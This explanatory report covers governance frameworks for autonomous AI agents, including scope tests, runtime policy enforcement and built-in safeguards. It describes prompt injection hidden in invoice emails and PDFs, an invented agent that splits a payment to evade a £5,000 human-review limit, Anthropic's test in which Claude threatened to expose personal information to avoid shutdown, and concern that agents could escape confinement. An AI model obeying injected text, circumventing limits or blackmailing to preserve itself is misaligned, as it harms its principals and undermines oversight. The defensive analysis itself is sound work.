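# Governance frameworks for autonomous AI agents: scope, urgency and institutional adoption

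## What an autonomous AI agent is and who can govern it

An autonomous AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over several steps, using software tools that change things outside itself, with little or no human approval of individual steps. Organisations already use agents to write code, answer customers and process insurance claims. A governance framework for agents is a set of rules, roles and technical measures that determines what agents may do, who checks them and who is responsible for them.

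That definition of an agent is one of several in use. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition, and the companies they quote differ. OpenAI defines an agent as a system that accomplishes tasks independently on a user's behalf. Anthropic defines it as a system in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. A program that pays invoices by a fixed script would meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), citing the researcher Navaie, reports that no clear legal definition existed at the end of 2025.

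### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot takes a question and returns text, and the person who asked decides what to do with it. The text comes from a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of writing how to continue a passage. An agent runs the same kind of model in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a repeating cycle in which the system plans how to make progress, acts with the tools available and observes the outcome. The report does not count a system without that loop as an agent. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four UK regulators coordinate, makes nearly the same distinction. It still counts a system that looks up live information as an assistant, but the system becomes an agent when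 it uses that information to plan and carry out a task of several steps.

The model in an AI agent only produces text. Software around it, which Reid and colleagues call the harness, gives the model a goal and a list of tools. A tool is a function the model can call, such as "look up a supplier" or "send a payment". To call one, the model outputs the tool's name and the values to use. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model's output indicates that the task is complete, or when it reaches a limit set by the builders, such as a maximum number of rounds. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, from December 2024, describes agents as typically just language models using tools in a loop.

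Older automation differs in who picks the next step. In what Anthropic calls a workflow, a programmer has written the path in advance and the model fills in parts of it. In an agent, as *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) defines it, the language model settles the actions, their order and their number while the task runs. A reviewer can read a script before anyone runs it. Nobody can read an agent's path beforehand, because there isn't one yet. (Words like "plan" are shorthand. Reid and colleagues mean by it only that the output would count as planning if a person had produced it.)

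### One invoice, from email to payment

Suppose a firm installs an agent that reads its suppliers' invoices and pays those under £5,000 without asking. The firm is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. It is also the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work and gives it access to systems and data. The principal and the deployer can be different parties. When a travel company gives its customers an agent that books their holidays, the customer is the principal and the company is the deployer. The developer is whoever builds the model or the agent product. The invoice agent has two developers, the company that trained the language model and the company that built an accounting product around it.

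A cleaning company emails an invoice for £1,840. The harness passes the email and the attached PDF to the model, along with the firm's standing instructions. The model calls the lookup tool and gets back the supplier record, which contains the supplier's name, address, bank account and earlier invoices. The account matches, no earlier invoice has the same number and the amount is under the limit, so the model calls the payment tool. The harness checks that the agent has permission to pay, an access right that someone at the firm has granted, and sends the order to the bank. The bank moves the money and returns a confirmation, which the model reads before it marks the invoice as paid. The log records what the agent did at each step and when.

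An invoice for £6,200 would have taken the agent to a human checkpoint, where it must stop until a person approves. An agent's autonomy is how much it decides and does without such approval. Autonomy comes in degrees, and an agent with fewer checkpoints has more of it.

Five parties have a hand in that one payment:

| Step | Who controls it | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | The supplier and the deploying firm | The supplier writes the invoice; the firm decides whose mail reaches the agent |
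| The model reads it and picks an action | The model developer | Training, and with it how well the model reads figures and resists manipulation |
| The harness runs the tool | The product maker | Which tools exist, where checkpoints can go, what the log records |
| The agent checks the supplier and the limit | The deploying firm | Supplier records, permissions, the £5,000 threshold |
| The money moves | The bank | Its own limits and fraud checks |

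Microsoft's Payables Agent, part of its Business Central accounting software, watches a mailbox, extracts the invoice data, matches the supplier and drafts the entry. If it creates a record for a new supplier, the record stays blocked until someone at the firm releases it. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* explains that firms usually approve a new supplier and its bank account by calling the supplier's finance department, and that auditors often require this. The agent posts nothing to the accounts without human approval, according to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, and it works under its own user identity, so the log separates its entries from those of staff. According to Microsoft's instructions, only people with a specific right to configure the agent can set it up.

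Ramp, which sells bill-payment software, comes closer to the invoice agent. For eligible invoices, its system creates a virtual card for the exact amount, enters the card details on the supplier's payment site on the due date and then matches the transaction, all without manual steps. Ramp can also turn drafts into bills automatically, but the customer's approvers still have to sign off on them.

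Deployers have a larger share of control than it may seem. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) argues that even a perfectly aligned model, one that reliably does what people intend, would need limits on its authority, because authority is a property of the deployment, not of the model. The company that trained the model does not know about this firm's £5,000 threshold, for example. Toolkits for building agents also lack some of the controls a firm needs, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists what several of them leave out. OpenAI's Agents SDK, for instance, provides input and output checks and a trace of each run, but the deployer must add enforcement for individual actions.

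The deployer's weakness is that it is accountable for a model it did not train and, if it bought the product, for a harness it did not write. The DRCF paper uses the term "many hands problem" to describe how accountability fragments among model providers, system providers and deployers.

### Three ordinary failures

An AI agent can pay the wrong supplier by mistake when two have similar names and the invoice carries no tax number. Microsoft warns that its agent's supplier matches can be inaccurate. The agent first looks for a registration number, and otherwise relies on similar names and addresses and on an AI search of past transactions. Errors also compound, as Anthropic notes. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes a twenty-step task without error only about 82% of the time.

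The £5,000 limit caps the loss from each such payment but not the number of payments. Microsoft's product, which drafts but does not pay, handles up to 500 invoices a day. An agent that made payments at that rate, each just under the limit, could send out almost £2.5 million in a day before anyone read the log.

The second failure, prompt injection, requires an outsider to place text in material that a model will read, so that the model treats the text as a command. It works because the firm's instructions and the supplier's invoice both reach the model as text, and the model has no dependable way to tell which carries authority. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes one such campaign, which the email-security company Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. The emails carried fake invoices for around $88,000, appeared to come from the target's founders or chief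 executives, and went mostly to financial controllers. Each also contained an instruction meant for an email-reading agent, written in white one-pixel text and encoded in characters that do not display.

*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported the same month that the security company Barracuda had also found phishing emails built to manipulate both human readers and AI assistants. Another security company, Zscaler, had already found websites with hidden text that pushed agents towards cryptocurrency payments, according to *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026).

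Finding such messages shows that attackers are trying, but whether money moves depends on what the agent can do. An agent that only summarises email can mislead its reader, while one with a payment tool can send the money. An $88,000 invoice would stop at the invoice agent's human checkpoint, but the reviewer may well be the financial controller, whom the visible half of the email targets with a forged reply chain and an expiring 10% discount. Fraudsters already target people in that job on a large scale. *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) reports a single campaign in August of more than a million messages, in which fake executives told accounts departments to pay nearly $50,000. An attacker who guesses the checkpoint's threshold can also avoid human review by asking for a smaller sum, such as £4,900.

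Memory increases the risk, because an agent that stores what it read in a poisoned attachment can carry the fault into later tasks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives this as one reason why rules for models do not extend to agents. Microsoft tested its agent with malicious invoices but does not give the results in its FAQ.

In the third case, the agent goes wrong without being attacked or misreading anything. The cleaning company sends a bill for £7,000, due today. The payment tool returns an "amount over limit" error, so the agent sends two payments of £3,500. It has met its goal and each payment was within its permissions, but the firm wanted a person to look at any bill of £5,000 or more. Although this example is invented, Microsoft advertises that its agent can read an error message and adjust its input to clear the error. Customers want that ability when the error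 is a badly formatted date.

A check on single payments will miss the split, because the second £3,500 looks wrong only in light of the first. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* makes the general point that what a step means for governance depends on the steps before it. The firm should probably cap the total paid per invoice, but that would block only one way around the check. *Five Primitives* warns that an agent "will attempt things nobody anticipated."

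### What makes a rule bind

The party that could prevent a failure is often not the one that bears the loss. For example, if the product maker offers no daily cap on payments, the firm loses the money. Whether a rule could oblige the product maker to add a cap depends on the kind of rule.

Voluntary guidance binds only the organisations that adopt it. Examples are Singapore's model framework for agentic AI and the advice on adopting agents that Australia's signals intelligence agency issued with its Five Eyes partners. A technical standard is a published specification of, for example, how an agent identifies itself to a bank. Standards are usually voluntary too, but they become binding when a contract requires them or a regulator or court treats them as the expected practice.

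A contract binds the parties because they agreed to it and a court will enforce it, and it generally binds only them. The firm can enforce the product maker's promises, but the cleaning company, which went unpaid because its money was sent to a namesake, normally has no claim under that agreement. Reid and colleagues add that contract or platform terms can govern a connection between two organisations' agents, while an agent met on the open web may have no governance.

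Regulation is binding even on those who have not agreed to it, because a statute gives an authority power to set duties and punish breaches. The four regulators in the DRCF hold that existing UK regimes cover AI agents, and that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation using it. A court judgment binds the parties to the case, and in common-law countries a higher court's ruling also binds lower courts in similar later cases. Judgments come after the harm and require someone with a claim to bring. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) describes essential gaps in legal liability for what agents do, especially the liability of model developers.

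Weaker instruments, such as guidance, can gain legal force over time. If a firm copies a passage of guidance into its purchasing terms and its competitors do the same, a judge may rely on that common practice a few years later when deciding what a careful firm would have done.

Anyone governing the invoice agent therefore has to decide whether the rules should cover just this agent, any program that can move money, or only systems above some level of autonomy or possible harm. They also have to decide how urgent the matter is, and whether to set limits during design or after the agent has been at work for a while. Finally, they have to decide which institutions should write and enforce the rules, since the firm, the two developers and the bank each control a different part of the same payment.

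## Which agents a framework should cover

A framework needs to define which agents it covers, because rules that suit an agent with a payment tool make little sense for a program that tidies a calendar. Existing proposals use four criteria: autonomy (how much the agent does without a person's approval), capability (how powerful and general the underlying model is), reach (what the agent can change, such as a bank balance or a customer's record), and setting (where people use it, for example in hiring or in a court).

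### How much the agent does alone

Scales of autonomy are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for firms that build their own agents, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. ARC itself adopts the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), each named after the role left to the user. *The Mills Review* (Mills, July 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, adopts the same five levels.

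| User's role | What the user does, in Feng and colleagues | Example of the agent's work, in Mills |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Directs the work; the agent helps on request | Summarises product terms |
| Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over its tasks | Compares savings products with the user |
| Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads | Builds a plan for switching products and asks for preferences |
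| Approver | Signs off consequential actions and clears blockages | Prepares a transfer for approval |
| Observer | Reads the log; can only switch the agent off | Executes approved actions and logs them |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. In their running example, a user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI. An agent with the same model and tools can either suggest search terms while the user does the research, or choose the sources, run the analysis and deliver a finished report.

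The two versions of the scale define the top level, observer, differently. Feng's observer has an emergency off switch and no other control. Mills's observer sets limits beforehand, and the agent acts continuously within them. On Feng's scale the firm with the invoice agent is an approver, because it chose in advance which payments need its sign-off. On Mills's scale it looks more like an observer for every invoice under £5,000. A rule for "observer-level agents" would therefore cover the invoice agent on Mills's scale but not on Feng's. This could matter a good deal in finance. The law firm TLT reports in *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* that the review found the UK's accountability regime for senior managers copes with the operator, collaborator and consultant roles but may come under pressure at approver and observer.

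An agent's level of autonomy can also vary between users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that Anthropic examined millions of interactions and found that experienced users of Claude Code, its coding agent, more often let it proceed without checking each action but also interrupted it more often. The interruptions suggest that these users were still watching the agent, so a count of approvals alone may overstate how much control they gave up.

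Measuring an agent's autonomy is harder than naming levels of autonomy. Feng and colleagues sketch a test in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it scores below the pass mark, a user helps a little more in each round until it passes, and the amount of help it needed determines its level. An agent can therefore get a lower autonomy level because it makes mistakes. For example, an invoice agent that misread a tenth of its invoices and paid them anyway would fail the solo round and get a lower level, even though no one intervened in its work.

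*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) proposes counting consecutive actions instead. In its simplest version, an agent may take T consecutive steps without human involvement only if experience has shown that all runs of up to T−1 steps carry very low risk. Regulators could check such a limit without knowing the state of the world around the agent, which is an advantage. But the number of steps can be a poor measure of risk, since an agent can make a wrong payment in a few steps but needs at least a thousand to read a thousand web pages.

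A framework that selects agents by autonomy would cover every agent that acts alone, including harmless ones. Feng and colleagues themselves describe a highly autonomous agent whose only tool is a calculator. They also compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that first needs a user's simple approval. The two agents have different autonomy levels but pose similar risks, which counts against relying on levels.

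### How capable the model is

A capability test sets a framework's scope by what a model can do, before anyone has built an agent on it. Part of the EU's AI Act works this way. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones and could cause significant harm at scale. Providers that follow a voluntary code of practice must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. They must also test the model with tools attached, as it would run inside an agent.

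A capability test catches dangerous abilities early, but it misses a modest model with a payment tool. General ability is also a poor guide to how well an agent will do a particular job. In 2025 Anthropic had its Claude model run a small vending business. Claude found suppliers and managed stock but repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost. A later version did much better at Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Gardhouse and colleagues use the case to show that an agent's competence can be unpredictably uneven. The losses stayed small because the agent controlled only a vending business, and a capability test doesn't measure how much an agent controls.

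### What the agent can change

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe agents along four dimensions, each graded from 0 to 5. Besides autonomy, they grade efficacy, the power to affect an environment, which depends both on how much the agent can change there and on how much that environment matters to people. Goal complexity runs from one simple aim to many subgoals that the agent must balance, and at the top to goals it generates itself. Generality is the range of tasks it can do. They grade four systems, all of them old by now:

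| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy grade, so an autonomy test would treat a Go program like a system that can operate a computer. A generality test would also mislead, because a self-driving car scores lower than a chatbot even though the car can kill someone. Efficacy sorts all four systems more sensibly and comes closest to a test of reach.

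Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want regulators to use all four grades, for different purposes. An agent's autonomy should determine how closely people monitor it, from periodic review to continuous monitoring with an override. Its efficacy indicates how much risk it poses and therefore which safety requirements it should meet. Goal complexity affects how hard it is to check the result. A reviewer can compare a summary with one that a person wrote, but has no such reference for a long plan with competing aims. Generality helps decide whether rules for one sector are enough.

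Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale combines the size of an agent's impact with three kinds of environment: simulated, physical and "mediated", where a person must carry out whatever the agent proposes. The invoice agent's bank transfers fit none of these environments well, because no person has to carry them out and the agent handles no physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer it as a rough guide and suggest that considering speed, scale and reversibility could improve it.

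A reach test based on access would easily cover the transfer. But it is too broad, because it would also cover a short script that pays the rent each month. It therefore needs a minimum threshold, such as one for the largest loss the system could cause before someone could stop or reverse it. The test also misses harm that a system causes by influencing people, as when a chatbot with no tools talks its user into a bad investment.

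### Where people use it

The AI Act's main duties for AI systems depend on the setting in which a system is used. A system is "high-risk" if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its intended use falls in one of eight areas, which include education and the administration of justice. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, illustrates this in *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*. An agent that summarises internal documents may trigger few duties, but it may become high-risk, even with the same model, if someone connects it to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants.

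The approach focuses on people with much at stake, such as job applicants. It works less well for a general-purpose agent, which has no single setting. The European Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms. A bare disclaimer would not be enough if those uses remained feasible and foreseeable. Classification is difficult even for ordinary AI. Gardhouse and colleagues cite an expert study of 106 uses, nearly 40% of which had no clear risk class.

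### Five hard cases

For a fair comparison, each test needs a definite threshold. Suppose the autonomy test covers agents at Feng's approver level and above, and the capability test covers agents built on the most advanced models. The reach test covers agents that can move money or change records or equipment without a person's approval, if the possible loss exceeds a set amount. The setting test covers the settings on the EU's list.

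| Case | Autonomy | Capability | Reach | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invoice agent | Covered | Depends on the model | Covered | Missed |
| A program that drafts payments but cannot send them | Covered | Depends on the model | Only for records it can edit | Missed |
| A coding agent confined to a test machine | Covered if it works alone | Depends on the model | Missed while the machine is sealed | Missed |
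| An agent run only inside a developer's laboratory | Covered if it works alone | Covered if the model is advanced | Depends on the laboratory's connections | Missed |
| Fifty low-risk agents that do harm together | Judged one by one | Only through a shared model | Each falls below the floor | Missed |

The capability test gives the firm using the invoice agent an incentive to switch to a cheaper, weaker model. The switch would take the agent outside the framework, but more of the firm's money would go to the wrong suppliers. The setting test doesn't cover the agent because paying suppliers is not on the EU's list.

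The **drafting program** sits at the same level as the invoice agent on Feng's scale, although only the invoice agent can send £4,900 by itself. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel see a big difference between a system that recommends trades and one that executes them. How much that difference matters depends on the reviewer. Microsoft's drafting agent can handle 500 invoices a day, which would leave one person working eight hours less than a minute to review each. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of the approver role. Lighter rules for a drafting program are reasonable only if the firm has some evidence that its reviewers catch bad drafts.

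A coding agent on a test machine may write and run programs for hours with nobody watching. If the machine is isolated, the worst result is that someone has to wipe it. A machine is not isolated if it can download software or holds a working password to the company's code. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also note researchers' concern that highly capable agents could get around their confinement. The more capable the model, the less a framework should rely on a developer's assurance that the agent cannot affect anything outside its machine.

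A test based on where an agent is used misses laboratory agents, which have no customers and no declared use. A test based on capability can apply earlier. Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the EU's AI Office when it expects a model in training to cross the systemic-risk threshold. Developers need room for experiments that would be unacceptable outside a laboratory. In one, Anthropic put Claude in a simulated company, where it read in emails that managers planned to shut it down. Claude threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. The experiment harmed nobody, and a rule that discouraged such tests would leave developers knowing less. But a laboratory can have connections to the outside, and the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 involved agents being tested internally.

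None of the tests handles groups of agents well, because each test covers one agent at a time. Fifty firms might each have an agent that may move £400,000 of spare cash between the firm's own accounts. Each transfer is easy to reverse. But if the agents all run on the same model and read the same false report about a small bank, together they could withdraw £20 million in a morning. Mills warns of this kind of correlated behaviour where firms share models and data, and recommends system-wide monitoring. The EU's code addresses the problem at the model level, listing coordination failures and collusion between AI systems among the sources of risk. A single firm running all fifty agents could cap their combined transfers, but when each agent belongs to a different firm, only the bank, the model's provider or a regulator has much chance of seeing the pattern.

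### Whether some agents should not exist

Choosing which agents a framework should cover assumes that all of them can be governed acceptably. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reject that assumption for fully autonomous agents. They describe five levels of control. At the lowest, the model has no influence on how the program runs. At the next three, it chooses between paths, then picks tools, then decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest, it writes and runs new code.

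Mitchell and colleagues' case against full autonomy depends on the last step, when an agent can write its own code. Before that, developers decide which functions exist and can, for example, block all contact with third parties. An agent that writes its own code can create the functions they left out, and perhaps override human control altogether. Mitchell and colleagues examine fourteen values, including safety, privacy and efficiency, and conclude that risks to people grow as users hand over control, and that full autonomy offers no clear benefit in return. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control.

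The analysis draws on research, product descriptions and news reports but has no accident rates for the different levels of autonomy, so the steady rise in risk is a reasoned expectation, not a measurement. Its historical example also fits a test based on what a system can affect better than one based on how autonomous it is. In 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and people found the error by comparing separate warning systems. The computers weren't writing their own code, but they were dangerous because their warnings could have led to the launch of weapons.

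Feng and colleagues argue that careful development of observer-level agents may be justified in a closed environment, where their actions have no outside effects. They add that users can sometimes make results worse, for instance when the material is too complex for them to follow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are stricter, and consider full autonomy undesirable unless the agent is wholly contained, reliably aligned and significantly limited in its capabilities.

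Part of the disagreement is about what "fully autonomous" means. Mitchell and colleagues object to agents that write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table of levels counts any model that creates and executes new code. Their objection applies to the coding agent only if a sealed test machine is not a predefined constraint, and in that case they oppose a common type of programming tool. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) uses the phrase for AI that develops its own objectives. The invoice agent meets none of these definitions but could still empty an account. The case against full autonomy is persuasive where an agent can do irreversible things in the outside world and nobody can overrule it, but much weaker where the agent is confined to a sealed machine.

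### Whether agents need a category of their own

The European Commission believes the AI Act's definitions of "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" already cover agents, according to Steptoe's *AI Agents Navigating Emerging Risks and Compliance Challenges Under EU Law*. The EU lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky was less confident and warned that the definition might not cover agents' autonomous actions, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*.

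The Act defines an AI system by its outputs, which include "decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments". A tool call is an output that the harness carries out, so the definition probably covers agents that make them, and Gardhouse and colleagues agree that most agents qualify. However, the Act imposes few duties unless the system is also high-risk, so most of its requirements don't apply to the invoice agent, even though it meets the definition.

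That gap is the best argument for a separate category. Spending caps and limits on tool use matter a great deal for an agent and hardly at all for a program that only scores loan applications. The argument against a separate category is that the meaning of "agent" is unstable. Lassiter and Bent use five dimensions to describe how agent-like a system is, including the ability to learn and to stay consistent over time, and systems can have more or less of each. Mills observes that people already call older rules-based workflows "agentic". If the label carried legal duties, sellers would have a reason to drop it. A supplier who goes unpaid also suffers the same harm whether an agent or an ordinary script made the mistake.

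A better solution is to keep risk-based rules for all AI and add a test of what each system can access. For deployers, this test should set the minimum level of access at which a system is covered, and the system's autonomy should determine how many checks it needs. Mills comes close to this view, saying that an AI system's regulatory significance depends on what it may do, how much it decides for itself and where it needs human approval. Model developers should also face a capability test, because they run powerful agents before any deployer exists. Rules can then add duties for particular uses, such as hiring. Someone still has to assess what separate systems, like the fifty agents, can do together.

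An agent's reach can change quickly, so classifying it once at launch is not enough. Someone at the firm could give the drafting program a payment tool in a few minutes, and it would then have the same reach as the invoice agent. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, and that would have to be renewed whenever its tools or environment change.

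## Whether governance has to be built in from the start

A firm may take much longer to add safeguards to an agent than to add a tool. Built-in governance means limits, records and responsibilities that are part of an agent's design and a condition of running it. Add-on governance means rules, reviews or monitoring added after the agent is designed or deployed. Writers who prefer built-in governance often call governance "foundational", a word that covers at least four separate claims.

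### Four meanings of "foundational"

The claim that governance must be built in from the start can mean four things. One is that designers should settle an agent's limits early. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) argues that responsibility, auditability and reversibility should be design decisions, not retrofits after deployment. Another is that the system itself must block forbidden actions, because a written policy can't. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls rules in a prompt a "Pretty Please" request, which may guide the model but doesn't guarantee compliance. Some people mean that safeguards should be a condition of deployment, so that an agent without a log or a spending cap doesn't launch. Others mean that agents need their own rules, and that extending the rules for software, data or staff isn't enough.

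One can easily accept some of these claims and reject others. Suppose a firm buys a finished invoice agent and a year later puts a program between the agent and the bank to block payments above a daily total. The firm has strong enforcement without any early design. A developer who writes careful rules into the prompt on the first day has planned early but still has no way to block a payment. A firm could also require a director to sign a form before any agent runs, and never check anything again.

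Whether agents need their own rules is a separate question from whether governance has to be built in from the start. A lawyer who thinks existing law is sufficient could still insist on a payment cap in the agent's software. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* cites the scholar Saloustrou, who sees the EU AI Act as a "proof of concept" for governing agents. Singapore instead wrote a framework specifically for agents. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the framework's case studies rank actions partly by severity and reversibility and don't allow the agent to take those in the top tier.

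### The argument, premise by premise

The argument for building governance in usually has four premises:

1. Agents act faster than people can review what they do.
2. Nobody can undo some of their actions.
3. Nobody can reconstruct missing permissions and records afterwards.
4. Changes cost more once other people and systems depend on the design.

The conclusion is that the limits have to come first.

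The best evidence against the premise about speed comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined 998,481 tool calls by agents running on the company's models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The study also found that experienced Claude Code users interrupt it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts work until it stops.

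But people were involved in only 67% of calls on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest. Full auto-approval rose from roughly 20% of sessions among newer users to over 40% among those who had run 750 sessions. Interrupting an agent works only if somebody is watching, and nobody may be watching an invoice agent that works overnight. A person can easily watch the median turn, which lasts about 45 seconds, but about one turn in a thousand lasts over 45 minutes.

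The premise therefore holds for many agents, but it doesn't show that governance has to be built in from the start. The slow part is the human reviewer. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor called FORGE that checks each proposed action automatically. In customer-service tests, the median check took less than a millisecond. Speed is a reason to automate the check, but the firm can still install it after someone else has built the agent.

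Irreversible actions look rare. Anthropic used Claude to classify the calls in its sample, and Claude classed only 0.8% as irreversible, such as an email to a customer. That is still about 8,000 calls. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file. An agent whose job is to send money would have a much larger share of irreversible calls.

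Designers can reduce that share. Safin and Balta propose six tactics, including write staging, which holds a change as a draft until someone or something commits it. Microsoft's payables agent uses draft entries in a similar way. Where drafts are impossible, the check has to run before the action, because a review of the log could find a fraudulent payment only after it was made. The check is a condition of that one action, so a firm could run the invoice agent in draft-only mode for months while it builds the payment check.

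The premise about records is the strongest. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which an early step deletes a warning instead of marking it as resolved. No later tool can tell whether the deletion was justified, because the evidence no longer exists, and the paper therefore calls detection impossible. Permissions can be only partly fixed later. The firm can narrow an agent's access tomorrow, but if the agent has been using the finance director's login, nobody can establish afterwards which of them approved a payment in March.

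Firms can, however, start keeping records before anyone has written the rules. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) describes a method that summarises each run of an agent in a ledger, without reference to any policy, and checks the ledger against policies written later. A firm that keeps good records can thus postpone many of its rules. Keeping everything is risky, though, because the log contains the data that the rules should protect. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* suggests keeping the record of decisions for general audit and making the underlying content available only for investigations.

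### What older software shows about late changes

Software engineers have long believed that late changes cost more, but the evidence for this is weaker than its reputation suggests. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, looked for the effect in 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. In the overwhelming majority of their results, problems that waited until a later phase took no significantly longer to fix. They also found that nearly every citation for the belief led back to a 1981 book by Barry Boehm or to related work. The book's data came from large systems of the 1970s at companies such as IBM and Bell Labs. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM later reported that fixes after delivery cost 137 and 117 times as much as early ones on large projects, but nobody can check the underlying figures.

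The result may not transfer to agents. All 171 projects followed the same development method, which the employer of two of the researchers promotes, and careful teams may catch their expensive mistakes early. Menzies and colleagues reply that the method mainly logs work and changes projects little. More importantly, they measured repairs across the phases of a project, while the premise is mostly about changes that other organisations have to accept. Their review also includes a case that favours early design. The cost of fixes rose only slowly on a missile defence system with a million lines of code, which Boehm attributed to a process that had removed the architectural risks first.

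Email shows how hard it is to fix a design once others depend on it. Its basic protocol dates from 1982 and has no way of confirming who sent a message. Engineers later added checks on the sender's domain, which help, but each organisation has to set them up for itself, and forged invoices still reach finance departments.

Privacy by design means deciding what data a system collects, and who can see it, while designing the system. Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation makes this a legal duty in the EU. But the regulation also covered systems that were already running when it took effect in May 2018, so their owners had to retrofit them. The duty to build privacy in early is therefore not evidence that adding it later fails. Building it in early does make sense for preventing leaks, because a later safeguard cannot recall data that strangers have already copied.

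Security engineers have successfully retrofitted one kind of protection, the reference monitor, which is a checkpoint that every attempt to use a protected resource must pass through. Palumbo and colleagues recount how researchers found ways to insert such checks into finished programs by rewriting the compiled code. This partly answers *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026), which warns that a safeguard added afterwards can be "bypassed, forgotten or worn down", while a built-in one holds "as long as it lies on the path of the act". A checkpoint added late can also meet that condition, provided that every action passes through it.

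A companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, supports both sides. It says that basic architectural decisions become locked in at the design stage, and that the chance to add meaningful controls can shrink substantially after deployment. But it also says that pre-deployment tests poorly predict how an agent will behave in use, which means that designers cannot foresee every limit it will need. The report describes its findings as exploratory.

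### Rules about sequences

A checkpoint needs rules to apply, and a rule about single actions misses harm that arises from several. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, from March 2026, therefore defines a policy as a function of everything the agent has done so far in a task:

π(A, P, s∗, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent and what the firm has registered about it, such as its purpose and owner. P is the path of steps the agent has completed so far, each with its type, input and output. The proposed next action is s∗. Σ stands for shared facts about all the firm's agents, for instance that one of them has opened a confidential file. The result is the probability that the proposed action would break the policy. The function must be deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same result and an auditor can recompute any decision later.

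Ordinary access control is a special case that typically uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. It gives 0 if the agent may take that type of action and 1 if it may not, whatever happened before. An instruction in a prompt makes some paths less likely but doesn't evaluate any of them, so it isn't a policy in this sense.

Suppose the invoice agent, which can already email suppliers about their invoices, is also allowed to issue refunds, which means it can open customer records. Access control gives 0 for both opening a record and sending an email. One day a supplier's PDF contains hidden text asking for the customer list, and the agent opens the list and emails it to the supplier. The firm had good reasons to grant each permission, but the two actions together leak customer data.

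One of the paper's example policies would catch the email. The firm gives each data source a sensitivity level, and the system records the highest level the agent has accessed. When the agent tries to send something outside the firm, the policy calculates a score by dividing that level by the maximum on the scale. If customer records rate 4 out of 5, the email scores 0.8. The same email would have scored 0 if the agent had not yet accessed anything sensitive. The firm decides which scores allow an action, which hold it for a person to review and which end the task.

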